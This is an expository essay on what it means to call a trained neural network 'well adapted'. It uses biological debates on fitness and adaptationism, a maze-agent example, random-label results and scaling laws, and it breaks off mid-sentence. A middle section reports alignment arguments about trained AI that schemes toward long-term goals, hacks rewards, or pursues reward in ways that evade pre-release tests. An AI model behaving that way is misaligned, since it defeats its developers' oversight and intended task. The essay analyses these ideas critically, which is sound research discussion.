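# Reference classes and fitness metrics for judging whether a trained network is well adapted

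## What does it say to call a trained network well adapted?

Calling a trained neural network *well adapted* means that it does better than some set of alternatives by some measure. Biologists use the phrase for organisms that suit the conditions they live in, and machine learning researchers have borrowed it because trained networks also look made for their circumstances. These researchers seldom name the alternatives or the measure. The omission matters because a network can beat one set of alternatives and lose to another, so two people can agree on every recorded score and still disagree about whether the network is well adapted.

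### Networks and training

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple, connected units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, combines them and passes a number on. Every connection has a *weight*, a number that strengthens or weakens the signal along it. The layout of units and connections is the network's *architecture*, which designers normally choose before training. Given an architecture, a *weight setting* (a value for every weight) determines how the network responds to any input.

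Training is a search for a good weight setting. The designers choose a *loss*, a number that is lower when the network's outputs on a set of examples are less wrong. *Gradient descent* computes which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, moves all the weights a little that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. In reinforcement learning, the network controls an *agent*, a program that acts in some environment, and training adjusts the weights to increase a *reward*, the score that the designers' rule gives to what the agent does.

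*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) points out that the search usually begins from random weights, whereas natural selection has shaped brains before any learning starts. A *seed* is the number that fixes those starting weights and the other random choices of a run, such as the order of the examples, so changing only the seed produces a different network. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one point in the run.

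Designers also compute a *held-out score*, the network's performance on data or environments that they used neither to train nor to choose it. The *intended task* is separate from all these numbers. It is what the designers want the network to do, and a loss or a reward may capture it well or badly.

### Who makes the claim

The best-known version in neuroscience comes from Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*. They argue that brains and artificial networks both work by "direct fit", which means adjusting a great many weights to fit a great many examples without any explicit rule for what generated the examples. They also describe evolution as blind fitting, and compare a network adapted to a behaviour to an organism adapted to a niche. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* applies this comparison to how vision develops.

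Hasson and colleagues acknowledge and demonstrate one limit of such fitting. They trained a network of 902 units and about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine curve, all with *x* between −5 and 5, and tested it on new points between −15 and 15. The network predicted as well as the true formula inside the training range but failed outside it. They then made up a world in which points follow the sine curve only in the middle and an arbitrary wiggle on both sides, and retrained the network on examples from the whole range. The retrained network predicted new points well throughout, while the sine formula failed outside the middle. Whether the network or the formula is better fitted therefore depends on the world that supplies the test points and on how much of it the training examples covered.

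Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, likens training to evolution because both are "locally-greedy optimization", meaning that each improves on what it has by small steps. This gives us reason to expect the trained weights to outperform nearby settings, but we can't infer from it how they compare with distant ones.

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, also use the comparison to predict motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, bases its predictions on the principle that an AI system will tend to contain whatever internal computations produce behaviour that gets those computations reinforced. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, argues more boldly that because hard tasks reward persistence, training on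 them will yield systems that doggedly pursue objectives, much as natural selection favoured people who went after hot meals and sharper axes.

"Training favoured this", "the network is good at this" and "the network aims at this" are different claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the next. Calling a network well adapted makes the second claim, and we need to state that claim properly before we can say how it bears on the other two.

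### The claim in full

A complete claim has five parts:

1. a network, *w*;
2. a *fitness metric* *F*, the score that ranks *w* and its alternatives (if the score is a loss, reverse its sign, so that higher is always better);
3. an environment, meaning the data or situations in which the networks earn their scores;
4. a *reference class* *R*, the set of alternative networks, together with a measure *μ* that states how much each alternative counts, with the shares adding up to 1;
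5. a standard, the bar that *w* has to clear.

The first four parts fix a single number:

*q* = *μ*{ *w′* in *R* : *F*(*w′*) ≥ *F*(*w*) }

In words, *q* is the share of the reference class that scores at least as well as *w*. A small *q* means that few alternatives match it. (Its negative base-2 logarithm goes by the name of functional information.)

People use "well adapted" to mean at least three things. The first is that *w* is the best in its class, so no *w′* in *R* has a higher *F*. The biologists Reeve and Sherman's 1993 definition of an adaptation has this form. The second is that *w* is in the top fraction of its class, with *q* no larger than a stated threshold such as 0.01. The third is that *w* beats a stated baseline by at least a margin *m*, so *F*(*w*) ≥ *b* + *m*, where *b* is the baseline's score.

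A network can meet one of these standards without meeting another. If *R* contains *n* equally weighted networks, including *w*, the best of them has a *q* of at least 1/*n*, so being the best of three cannot put a network in the top 1%. In an infinite class, a network that is not the best can still have a *q* of zero, because the better networks can be so sparse that *μ* gives them no share. Moreover, *q* depends only on the order of the scores, so a network that wins narrowly gets the same *q* as one that wins by a wide margin. The margin standard separates these two cases, but it depends on the scale of the score.

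*Functional symmetry and reproducibility of the evolutionary process* uses a small network as a model of an evolving species, and all five parts are easy to identify in its search procedure, which is rare. Each round makes one variant by adding a random increment to every connection of the current network, and another by subtracting the same increments. The current network and both variants run on the same stream of 100 symbols. The procedure keeps the network with the smallest sum of squared errors, and starts another round if that error is still above a required level.

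The survivor of a round is by construction the best of the three networks in its class, with *q* = 1/3 unless there are ties. This would be true even if all three performed very badly. The required level of error is a separate standard, and it is the part of the procedure that a very bad network would fail to meet.

### Six agents in a maze

Suppose some designers want an agent that finds its way out of mazes. They reward it for stepping on a green tile, and in all 100 training mazes the green tile is the exit. They also build 100 new mazes in which the green tile is not the exit. The table gives invented scores, each out of 100 mazes. The first column of scores counts the training mazes in which the agent earned the reward, the second counts the new mazes in which it did so, and the last counts the new mazes in which it reached the exit.

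| Agent | Where it comes from | Training reward | Held-out reward | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | End of run 1 | 97 | 70 | 3 |
| B | Earlier checkpoint of run 1 | 88 | 78 | 15 |
| C | End of run 2, a new seed | 95 | 85 | 9 |
| D | End of run 3, a new seed | 93 | 31 | 81 |
| E | End of run 4, a different architecture | 90 | 66 | 11 |
| F | Untrained, random weights | 6 | 7 | 6 |

If all six agents count equally, agent A ranks first on training reward, with *q* = 1/6. It ranks third on held-out reward, with *q* = 1/2, and last on reaching the exit, with *q* = 1. Even the untrained agent reaches the exit more often, because it sometimes wanders there at random, while A walks to the green tile and stays there. Only the mazes differ between the first two columns, and only the scoring rule differs between the last two.

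A's rank on held-out reward depends on which networks we compare it with. A ranks below B, an earlier checkpoint from the same run, and above both E and F. It ranks second in a group with C and D, which share its architecture but differ in seed.

Changing the measure on a reference class can affect the result as much as changing its members. Suppose the untrained agent represents all the random weight settings, nearly all of them useless, and so gets 90% of the measure, while the other five agents get 2% each. A's *q* on held-out reward then falls from 0.5 to 0.06, which moves A from the middle of the class to the top tenth even though no agent's score has changed.

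Whether A counts as well adapted also depends on the baseline. On held-out reward, A scores 63 points above the untrained agent, which would satisfy most people, but 8 points below its earlier checkpoint.

The right metric depends on whether we are asking about the agent's use or the origin of its behavior. Only the last column matters to anyone about to use the agent, since the designers wanted one that gets out. But a person who wants to know why A walks to green tiles has to look at the training reward, because gradient descent acted on that reward.

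### Present performance and history

A network's *adaptedness* is how well it does now, by a stated metric, against a stated reference class. An *adaptation* is a feature that the network has because training favoured it for its effect, so calling a feature an adaptation is a claim about the past. Philosophers of biology have long drawn this distinction. Lewens (2008) illustrates it in *Adaptation* with a screwdriver, which may be good at levering the lids off paint tins although nobody designed it for that.

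Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Adaptation, Perfection, Function*, show that a trait can be an adaptation without helping the organism now, or help without being an adaptation. On their account, the human appendix is an adaptation that no longer helps. It evolved because it housed bacteria that digested cellulose for distant ancestors. Reading helps a great deal in modern societies but is probably a side effect of older abilities.

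Both kinds of case occur in networks. Agent A is drawn to green tiles because training rewarded it for going to them, and in the new mazes this makes it harder to get out. Hasson and colleagues describe GPT-2, a 2019 language model that was trained to predict the next piece of text across 8 million documents and turned out to be able to do some summarising, question answering and translation. Its ability to translate counts as adaptedness if the comparison is with, say, an untrained network. Whether it is also an adaptation depends on whether the documents held enough translated passages for the skill to have lowered the loss, which a translation score cannot show.

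Elber-Dorozko makes this point against the direct-fit view and related views in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*. In one of her cases, Yamins and colleagues trained several network architectures to classify objects in images and kept the one that performed best. Activity in its highest layer predicted about half of the variance in the responses of individual neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. The proposed explanation was that evolution and development had selected the brain area for high performance on tasks like those the network was trained on.

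Elber-Dorozko replies that a system can have a capacity it was not optimised for. A scientist who builds a radiator to model the heat of a light bulb, which is a by-product, will match the output but miss the mechanism. Similarly, people can play chess, but their brains were not adapted for it, so it would be astonishing if a program built to play chess worked the way they do. The reply shows that good performance is weak evidence about the history of a brain or a network, but not that the classification model is wrong.

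The alignment arguments go in the opposite direction, from history to present performance and then to aims. The first step fails for Agent A, which comes last on the intended task even though training heavily favoured its behaviour. The second step has a harder problem, because in the mazes where Agents A and D were both trained, "go to the green tile" and "go to the exit" earned exactly the same reward. The reward therefore could not distinguish an agent that tracks the tile from one that tracks the exit.

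*The behavioral selection model* includes ties of this kind. Under its simplified picture of training, three sorts of motivation are all "maximally fit": the pursuit of reward, or of something close to it in the chain of causes; the pursuit of some long-term end for which being deployed is a useful means, which the essay calls scheming; and a patchwork of narrower drives that together earn full reward. The three would lead to very different conduct after training.

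The essay chooses among them using what it calls implicit priors, such as how simply a network could represent each motivation and how many distinct motivations of each sort there are. These priors play the role of *μ* in the five-part claim, and nobody has measured them. The essay treats fitness as one important factor among several. It notes that many current models probably finish training without certain kinds of reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task) that the reward would have favoured, because they never produced that behaviour during training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also concedes that the behavioral selection model leaves out more concrete ways motives could form.

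The fitness metric is also unsettled. If developers test a system before release and drop it when it misbehaves, an agent that purely seeks reward is no longer maximally fit, because a test that offers reward for harmful conduct would expose it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* therefore sorts fitness-seeking systems by the exact score they would pursue, from the return on a single action to influence after deployment at the expense of reward. So far, the argument gives a list of possible aims for a network. A forecast would also require a measure over those aims and a settled metric.

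The If Anyone Builds It page assumes less, because it never claims that the aim will match the target. Its example is people, who came to want hot meals rather than descendants and eventually invented birth control. It does assume that persistence in general helps on hard tasks, which can be tested because it is a claim about performance.

### A network and its parts

The alignment essay uses "AI" to mean a whole set of weights, but it applies "fit" to *cognitive patterns*, which are computations within the network that influence what it does. A claim about the fitness of a part needs its own reference class, which must specify what would be there instead.

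Lewens illustrates the difficulty with a laser printer. If the ink cartridge is removed, no paper passes through the machine, yet it would be silly to conclude that the cartridge is for moving paper. Comparing it with a cartridge whose ink has a different density shows what it contributes to the printing. It can also be unclear what counts as one part. Sterelny and Griffiths ask whether the blue on a male mandrill's muzzle and the matching blue on its rump are one trait or two, and the boundaries of a circuit in a network are no clearer.

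The essay offers a rough way to handle removal, which is to set some weights to zero, or erase one direction in the network's internal activity, and measure how far the probabilities of its actions move. The size of the shift is the part's *influence*, which doesn't measure benefit. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that setting the weights of agent A's green-tile detection circuit to zero makes A wander about like the untrained agent. The circuit had a lot of influence, and compared with zeroed weights it raised held-out reward by 63 points but lowered exits reached by three. Compared with a circuit that detects exits as well as agent D's does, it lowered exits reached by 78 points.

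## How did biologists keep the same claim from being true by definition?

Critics of Darwin have long charged that the theory of natural selection is a tautology. The philosopher Herbert Spencer summed up the theory as "the fittest survive". If the fittest organisms are defined as those that survive and reproduce most, this phrase is true by definition, so no observation could count against it and it explains nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, biologists have often made the problem worse by defining fitness this way. C. H. Waddington, for example, held that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes [eggs and sperm] to the next generation".

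We could easily make the same mistake about networks by defining fit weights as the weights that training keeps. Every training run ends with some weight setting, so every trained network would be fit. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of the loss, gradient descent would make the outputs steadily worse, but the final weights would still count as equally fit because training kept them.

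A subtler version uses a real score but compares the network only with candidates that training rejected on that score. The surviving network is then guaranteed to score best, as in the search that keeps the best of three networks each round. To make a claim that could be false, we need a score we can define without mentioning what training kept, and alternatives that could have scored higher.

### Fitness as a disposition

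One way to avoid circularity is to define fitness by the problems an organism has to solve. The encyclopedia adapts a definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which *x* is fitter than *y* if *x*'s traits more fully solve the "design problems" the environment sets. But nobody can list or count these problems, and if they all amount to leaving more descendants, the definition is circular again. Network designers have an advantage because they can often write the problem down ("get out of the maze").

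Most philosophers of biology prefer a reply that Brandon gave in 1978, in an account of relative adaptedness, and Mills and Beatty gave in 1979. They treat fitness as a *disposition*, or propensity, to succeed. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and an organism can likewise be disposed to have many offspring and have none. The encyclopedia states the resulting definition roughly as follows:

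*x* is fitter than *y* in environment *E* if *x* has a probability above 0.5 of leaving more offspring than *y* in *E*.

Suppose two genetically identical seedlings grow side by side in the same soil, and a falling branch crushes one of them. The other seedling was fitter if fitness is actual survival, but if fitness is a disposition, the two were equally fit and one was unlucky. With fitness defined as a disposition, "the fitter leave more offspring" can be false in a particular case, and the disposition can help explain why it usually holds.

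The definition has trouble with the details, however. A bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed may lose them all, while a bird with a smaller brood raises every chick. Variation matters too, even when the averages are equal. In an example of Brandon's, organism *a* has 2 offspring every year, while *b* has 1 in odd years and 3 in even years. If each parent dies after breeding, ten generations leave *a* with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants and *b* with 3⁵ = 243. (The encyclopedia gives 512 for *a*, which is the figure after nine generations.)

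Brandon's repair is to subtract a correction from the expected number of offspring:

*A*(*O*, *E*) = Σ *P*(*Qᵢ*) *Qᵢ* − *f*(*E*, *σ*²)

Here *A* is the adaptedness of organism *O* in environment *E*, the *Qᵢ* are the possible numbers of offspring, *P*(*Qᵢ*) is the chance of each, and *σ*² is the variance. The problem is that Brandon allows *f* to be a different function in each case. Other researchers found that a lopsided distribution of offspring also matters, and that selection sometimes favours higher variance. According to the encyclopedia, the formula stands for an indefinitely long list of ways to measure fitness, and choosing the right one often requires already knowing what natural selection was supposed to explain.

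Sober (2001), in *Two Faces of Fitness*, discusses the related challenge of explaining why the definition should count offspring over one generation rather than several. Another objection is that a propensity can explain a long-run frequency only if it is something more than that frequency, and some philosophers deny that the two can always be told apart. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defends the propensity account against these objections. Her version refers to survival and reproduction in a particular environment and population over a specified number of generations, so the time span is part of the claim.

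These objections seriously weaken the hope of finding a single formula that covers every organism. They are much less of a problem for a claim about one population if someone has fixed the correction and the time span in advance, because that claim can still turn out false.

### Expected score on fresh data

The closest analogue for a network is its expected score on fresh draws of data:

*F*(*w*) = E[*s*(*w*, *d*)], with *d* drawn at random from *D*

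*D* is the source of the data, *d* is one draw from it (a maze, say), and *s*(*w*, *d*) is the score that weight setting *w* earns on that draw. *F*(*w*) is the average score over all the draws *D* could produce, including those nobody ever makes. The score on the training examples records actual success, like a count of offspring.

A test on a finite sample only estimates *F*. In the invented maze example, agent A's held-out reward was 8 mazes lower than that of its earlier checkpoint, B. If each agent had run on its own random sample of 100 mazes, the standard error of the gap would be about 6 mazes. The gap could then easily be due to chance, and A and B might be equally fit in the dispositional sense.

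The worry about chance and frequency is milder for a network when a program generates the data. If the program picks each maze with a known probability, the expected score is well defined before anyone runs a test. It is less well defined for text gathered from the internet, because there is no agreed process for drawing new samples.

Brandon's point about variance applies to networks whenever successes multiply, even though networks don't ordinarily breed. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any step fails. One network succeeds at every step with probability 0.75, and another alternates between probabilities of 1 and 0.5. Both average 0.75 per step, but if the steps are independent, the first finishes the task 5.6% of the time and the second only 3.1%. The score for such a task has to be success at the whole task rather than average success per step.

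A second possible analogue of fitness is the probability that a training run ends with a given kind of network. This looks more like leaving offspring, but it measures what training tends to produce rather than how good the product is. For example, training with the sign of the loss reversed is very likely to produce a bad network.

### The best variant now, or the one selection built?

The dispositional account doesn't specify what the organism is fitter than. Reeve and Sherman's 1993 definition, which sets the best-in-class standard, defines an adaptation as the variant with the highest fitness among a specified set of variants in a given environment. This definition doesn't depend on the variant's history, so what they call adaptation is really adaptedness.

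A definition like this is practical. Biologists can often measure how well variants do today but have poor access to evolutionary history, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* points out. The definition also requires biologists to name the competitors.

The objection to Reeve and Sherman's definition is that it can't tell us why a trait is there. If a reflex arose as a side effect of something else but has higher fitness than every variant on the list, the definition still counts it as an adaptation. In a 1979 critique of evolutionary explanations, usually called the "Spandrels" paper, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned against inferring a structure's origin from its use.

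Lauder (1993) sets out a historical test instead. The biologist identifies which kinds of performance might have raised fitness under a given *selective regime* (the conditions that determine which variants do better), and which changes in the organism might have affected that performance. The biologist then measures the performance of the ancestral trait and the new one. The new trait is an adaptation only if it outperforms the ancestral trait and arose after the selective regime changed.

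This test also has a reference class, but it contains only the new trait and its ancestor. A trait can pass by outperforming a poor ancestor and still be far worse than other traits the organism might have had. The best available variant can also fail because it is older than the regime, so neither definition can replace the other.

Lauder's test suits networks rather well. The ancestor is the *base model*, the network before the stage of training in question, and the change of regime is the start of training on a new reward. Developers can save the base model and run it on the same mazes as its descendant, which biologists can rarely do with an extinct ancestor. If the base model already walked to green tiles, the new reward did not create that habit. If the habit appeared later and raised the score, the new reward may be the cause, but ruling out other effects of further training requires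 a control, such as training on a reward that carries no information.

### Choosing the possible traits

Biologists who want to know whether a trait is the best one available often build an *optimality model*. They choose a set of possible traits, a measure of fitness and some constraints, and work out which trait in the set is fittest. Then they compare that predicted trait with the one real organisms have.

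The result depends heavily on which types are compared. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, note that in many models of sex ratio, the proportion of sons and daughters that a mother produces, all the competing types have broods of equal size. This limits the comparison to sex ratio. If brood size could vary too, a type might win by having more young.

Orzack and Sober call a constraint *global* if it is the same for every individual under study. For example, elephants' inability to escape predators by flying has no bearing on whether they are as well adapted as elephants can be. A trait is *locally optimal* if it is better than every alternative that the global constraints allow. *Local* constraints, such as a gene that affects two traits at once, might keep the population from reaching that trait.

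A locally optimal sex ratio, in this sense, has to do better than every other ratio in the model's set, including very different ones. "Local" means something else in machine learning, where a local optimum is a weight setting that no small change improves.

### How much did selection do?

Even with a set in hand, "selection made this trait" can mean several things. Orzack and Sober separate three hypotheses about a trait, each stronger than the one before:

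- **U** (ubiquitous): natural selection played some role in its evolution.
- **I** (important): natural selection was an important cause of its evolution.
- **O** (optimal): natural selection is a sufficient explanation of its evolution, and the trait is locally optimal.

They illustrate the gap between U and I with a gene that has two versions, one slightly better than the other. Let *s* be the fraction by which the worse version lowers fitness, and *N* the effective size of the population, roughly the number of individuals that breed. When 2*Ns* is far below 1, *drift* (random change from one generation to the next) affects the outcome far more than selection does. With *s* = 0.0001 and *N* = 100, 2*Ns* is 0.02, and a biologist can ignore selection when predicting the outcome. If *N* is a million and *s* is unchanged, 2*Ns* is 200 and selection matters a great deal. U is true of both populations,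 but I is true only of the second.

I can also hold without O. Sometimes the fittest organisms carry two different versions of a gene. Some of their offspring inherit two copies of the same version, so the best trait can't spread to the whole population however strongly selection favours it.

Orzack and Sober define *adaptationism* as the thesis that O is true of most traits above the level of molecules. They propose testing O with a *censored* model, in which natural selection is the only force that changes the trait. Selection is a sufficient explanation if this model predicts the trait accurately and adding other forces, such as drift, mutation or genetic constraints, would not significantly improve the prediction.

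Accuracy here means numerical accuracy. If a model predicts a surplus of daughters, finding some surplus supports it only weakly, because selection could have pushed the population toward the optimum without reaching it. The individuals also have to fit the prediction equally well. If they differ, a perfect match with their average doesn't show that any of them is optimal.

Of the hundreds of studies Orzack and Sober had looked at, only two groups met these requirements. In the first, Brockmann and her colleagues studied digger wasps, whose females either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. A female makes about a dozen of these decisions in her six-week life. The model predicted the best mix of digging and entering. In a New Hampshire population, the observed mix did not differ significantly from the predicted one, and the females did not differ significantly from one another.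 Orzack and Sober therefore accept O for that population, but the same model failed in Michigan.

The second group dealt with *Nasonia vitripennis*, a parasitic wasp. The researchers took 12 strains from one population, each descended from a single female, and compared their sex ratios with the predicted ones. For most strains, the sex ratios moved in the predicted direction. But for females laying eggs alongside other females, no strain had a rank correlation between observed and predicted ratios whose 95% confidence interval reached 0.95, and some strains fitted the predictions better than others. Orzack and Sober conclude that I is reasonable for these wasps and O is not.

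The requirement about individuals matters for networks too. Agents A, C and D in the maze example, which differ only in seed, reached the exit in 3, 9 and 81 of the new mazes, an average of 31. A theory that predicted 31 would match the average but be wrong about every agent. All three earned the reward in more than 90 training mazes, so a censored model that used only the reward couldn't predict which one finds exits unless we added the seed.

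### Brandon and Rausher's objection

Brandon and Rausher (1996), in *Testing adaptationism*, reply that both the hypothesis and the test are "seriously flawed". According to the encyclopedia, they argue that whether a trait is locally optimal is a separate question from how important selection was, so a test of selection's importance should not rely on optimality models. They also dispute how Orzack and Sober would assess the accuracy of the censored model and the fuller model.

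The first point seems right, and one of Orzack and Sober's own examples supports it. In the example, selection favours a mix of two habitat preferences, but every mother passes a single fixed preference to all her young. Selection can then explain why the population reaches the favoured mix, even though no mother produces that mix herself and so no individual is optimal. The separation is even clearer in a training run stopped after the first hundred steps. The loss may account for nearly every change in the weights so far, but the network will probably still be poor.

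A further problem, which Godfrey-Smith raised, is that the fuller model is usually more complex, and complex models tend to fit existing data better, partly by fitting the noise. A model of the maze agents with a separate adjustable number for each seed would reproduce all three results perfectly but would be useless for predicting a fourth. The fuller model is therefore justified only if it predicts results for agents that its builders haven't seen.

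Potochnik's *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* distinguishes a strong use of optimality models, which treats selection as the only important influence on an outcome, from a weak use, which claims only to represent selection's role accurately. She argues that biologists seldom intend the strong use. Godfrey-Smith, in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates claims about what selection did from the advice to look for good design first. The advice could be sound even if many traits turned out to serve no function. Brandon and Rausher agree that an adaptational approach may keep its value even if the general adaptationist thesis proves false or untestable. Someone studying a network can similarly start by asking what a circuit's function is, without assuming that it has one.

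### When one story fails and another takes its place

Gould and Lewontin's more basic objection was that when an adaptive explanation fails, its supporters replace it with another and never question whether the trait is an adaptation. Some biologists defend this practice by arguing that our knowledge of nature is always incomplete, so a failed model shows only that we have misunderstood what the trait is for.

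Claims that a network is well adapted can easily be made true by definition. For any network *w*, we can invent a metric that gives 1 to networks whose outputs match those of *w* exactly and 0 to all others. No network scores higher than *w* on this metric. We could also shrink the reference class until it contains only *w*, which is then the best in its class. Anyone who can change the metric or the class after seeing the scores can therefore call any network well adapted. For example, if agent A fails to find exits, its defender could say that it is adapted to green tiles. If another agent then does better on green tiles, the defender could leave that agent out of the comparison.

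Orzack and Sober answer that if this freedom made adaptationism untestable, it would also make the opposing view, *pluralism*, untestable. Pluralists hold that several forces contribute significantly to evolution, and stories about drift and constraint are just as easy to make up. The same applies to networks, since a critic can always find a metric on which a given network does badly. Orzack and Sober propose testing specific models and counting how many succeed. If 45 of 50 well-designed studies found local optimality, they would accept adaptationism. They allow a biologist to revise the constraints after a failure, but only if there is an independent reason for the change and the individuals then fit the new prediction equally well.

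For a network, this means choosing the metric, the data and the alternatives before looking at the scores, and recording that the claim failed if the scores don't support it. A new metric may be reasonable, but using it makes a new claim, which needs its own test on fresh data.

### Does a new architecture make a new organism?

The encyclopedia's entry on adaptationism explains local optimality as being better than any alternative that does not require "redefining" the organism. It is hard to say what would redefine a network. Changing the architecture might, but changing the weights presumably doesn't, since training changes them all the time.

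Orzack and Sober's rule for wasps is to treat as global whatever is the same across the individuals under study, and to let the trait of interest vary. The same rule may work for networks. The architecture stays the same during an ordinary training run, so a claim about how well gradient descent did with that architecture can leave out other architectures. Designers who try five architectures and keep one have made architecture a variable trait, so if they say they chose well, the other four belong in the reference class.

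The boundary between weight settings and architectures is not entirely sharp. Setting a connection's weight to zero has the same effect on the outputs as removing the connection, so many smaller architectures are already present among the weight settings of a larger one. Adding a new unit whose outgoing weights are zero also leaves the outputs unchanged, but it gives the network more weights to adjust, and some small changes to them may improve it. A weight setting that is a local optimum in the original architecture can therefore stop being one in the enlarged network.

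Eshel and Feldman, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, found a similar pattern in evolution. A population with a fixed set of genotypes may be unable to reach the best trait, but over a longer period mutation adds new genotypes and may remove the obstacle. Whether the population then reaches the optimum depends on the right mutations arriving in time and the environment staying stable for long enough. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't add this kind of variation to a network. It adjusts only the existing weights, so the designers, or a program they write, must add any new units.

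## When do training loss and held-out scores tell us anything?

A score is evidence that a network is well adapted only if a worse network would have scored lower. Scores on the training examples often fail this requirement, because a large network can fit almost any set of examples, including examples with no pattern to learn.

### Fitting labels that mean nothing

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that a network can classify its training data perfectly and still do no better than chance on new data. They trained several standard image networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then trained them again after replacing every label with a class picked at random. One network, a small version of the Inception architecture with about 1.65 million weights, classified every training image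 correctly in both runs, which differed only in their labels. On test images it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

When only some of the labels were corrupted, training accuracy still stayed perfect at every level of corruption, while the error on test images climbed steadily towards 90% as more labels were corrupted. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning.

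Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can produce any labelling of *n* examples that consist of *d* numbers each. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so *d* = 3,072. A network with 2 × 60,000 + 3,072 = 123,072 weights can therefore give all 60,000 images any combination of labels. Even if we fix the training labels at their correct values, each test image can still get any of the ten labels. So this modest architecture has at least 10^10,000 settings of its weights that tie with perfect scores on the training images but label the test images differently, with test scores from 0 to 100%.

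If the reference class contains only networks that fit the training images, they all tie on training accuracy and *q* = 1. Training accuracy still separates these networks from random weight settings, hardly any of which would classify 50,000 images correctly. It shows that training worked as a search, but not whether the network it found classifies other images well.

A perfect training score isn't a bad sign either, since many networks that fit their training data perfectly also do well on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews the classical theory, which limits the gap between a model's error on the training sample and its *true risk*, the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the same source. The limit depends on how flexible the whole class of possible models is, and for modern networks the class is so flexible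 that the limit is too loose to be informative.

A network that fits its training data perfectly and looks simple still has to be tested on held-out data. A popular explanation for why trained networks do well on new data is that gradient descent tends to find the simplest network that fits the training data. If so, we might hope to identify good networks by their simplicity alone. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems are about simple *classes* of models, and that no theorem connects an individual model's simplicity to its performance on new data.

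### Text that the network meets only once

The networks that learned random labels began to fit them only after several passes through the training set. We should expect this, because the first time a randomly labelled image appears, neither the image nor the earlier examples give any clue to its label. A network can beat chance on that first pass only by luck, and memorising an example lowers the loss only if the example appears again.

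During pretraining, many language models process most of their text about once. At each step, the training program computes the loss on a new batch of text before adjusting the weights. Because the batch has not yet influenced the weights, the recorded loss is very nearly a held-out loss. If the text were random characters, this loss would stay at the level of guessing no matter how many weights the network had.

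This no longer holds when the text repeats. Web pages are full of copied licences, quotations and mirrored articles, and developers who run short of text sometimes train on it several times. An average over the whole run is also misleading, because it includes losses from much earlier weights. Only the losses from the end of the run reflect how well the finished network performs, and only on text from the same source.

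The safest way to test a network that other people trained is on text written after its training. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) compared public language models on web pages collected in August 2026 to reduce overlap with the models' training text.

### A floor and a ceiling

Suppose a language model has a held-out loss of 1.97. To interpret this number we need to know how well a predictor would do if it had learned nothing, which is the *floor*, and how well the best possible predictor would do, which is the *ceiling*. (Because lower losses are better, the ceiling on performance is the lowest attainable loss. Researchers often call that number the loss floor, which is confusing.)

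In image classification, the floor is guessing and the ceiling is the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, which has the lowest true risk. This classifier can still make mistakes, because a blurry image of a cat can be indistinguishable from a blurry image of a dog.

Even a trivial predictor can get a perfect score on some metrics, such as calibration. A predictor is *calibrated* if, for example, the words to which it gives a 70% chance turn up 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a predictor which ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequency of each word is perfectly calibrated. A perfect calibration score therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything about how words follow one another.

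The usual loss for language models does leave room. Models read text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to it, in units called nats. Giving the right token a probability of 1/2 costs 0.69 nats, and giving it 1/100 costs 4.6. If *p* stands for the true probabilities of the next token in a given context and *q̂* for the network's probabilities, the average loss splits into two parts:

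average loss = E[*H*(*p*)] + E[KL(*p* ‖ *q̂*)]

A network's expected loss is the average over contexts of *H*(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q̂*), where *p* is the true distribution of the next token and *q̂* is the network's prediction. The *entropy*, *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p* log *p*, measures how unpredictable the next token is even to someone who knows the true probabilities. If four continuations are equally likely, for example, even a perfect predictor has an average loss of log 4 = 1.39 nats in that context. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(*p* ‖ *q̂*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q̂*), is zero if the network's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. The average entropy is the *irreducible loss*, and the average divergence is the *reducible loss*, the only part that depends on the network.

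### How much of the reducible loss has gone?

Nobody knows the true probabilities of English text, so researchers estimate the irreducible loss by training many networks of different sizes and extrapolating. The usual formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022, is a *scaling law*:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the observed losses. As *N* and *D* grow without limit, the last two terms vanish and the loss approaches *E*. Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted *E* as the entropy of natural text, according to *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026). That interpretation assumes that networks of this kind would approach the true probabilities as they grew. If they would not, the fitted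 *E* is higher than the entropy.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading positions and colours off a published plot, and refitted the formula:

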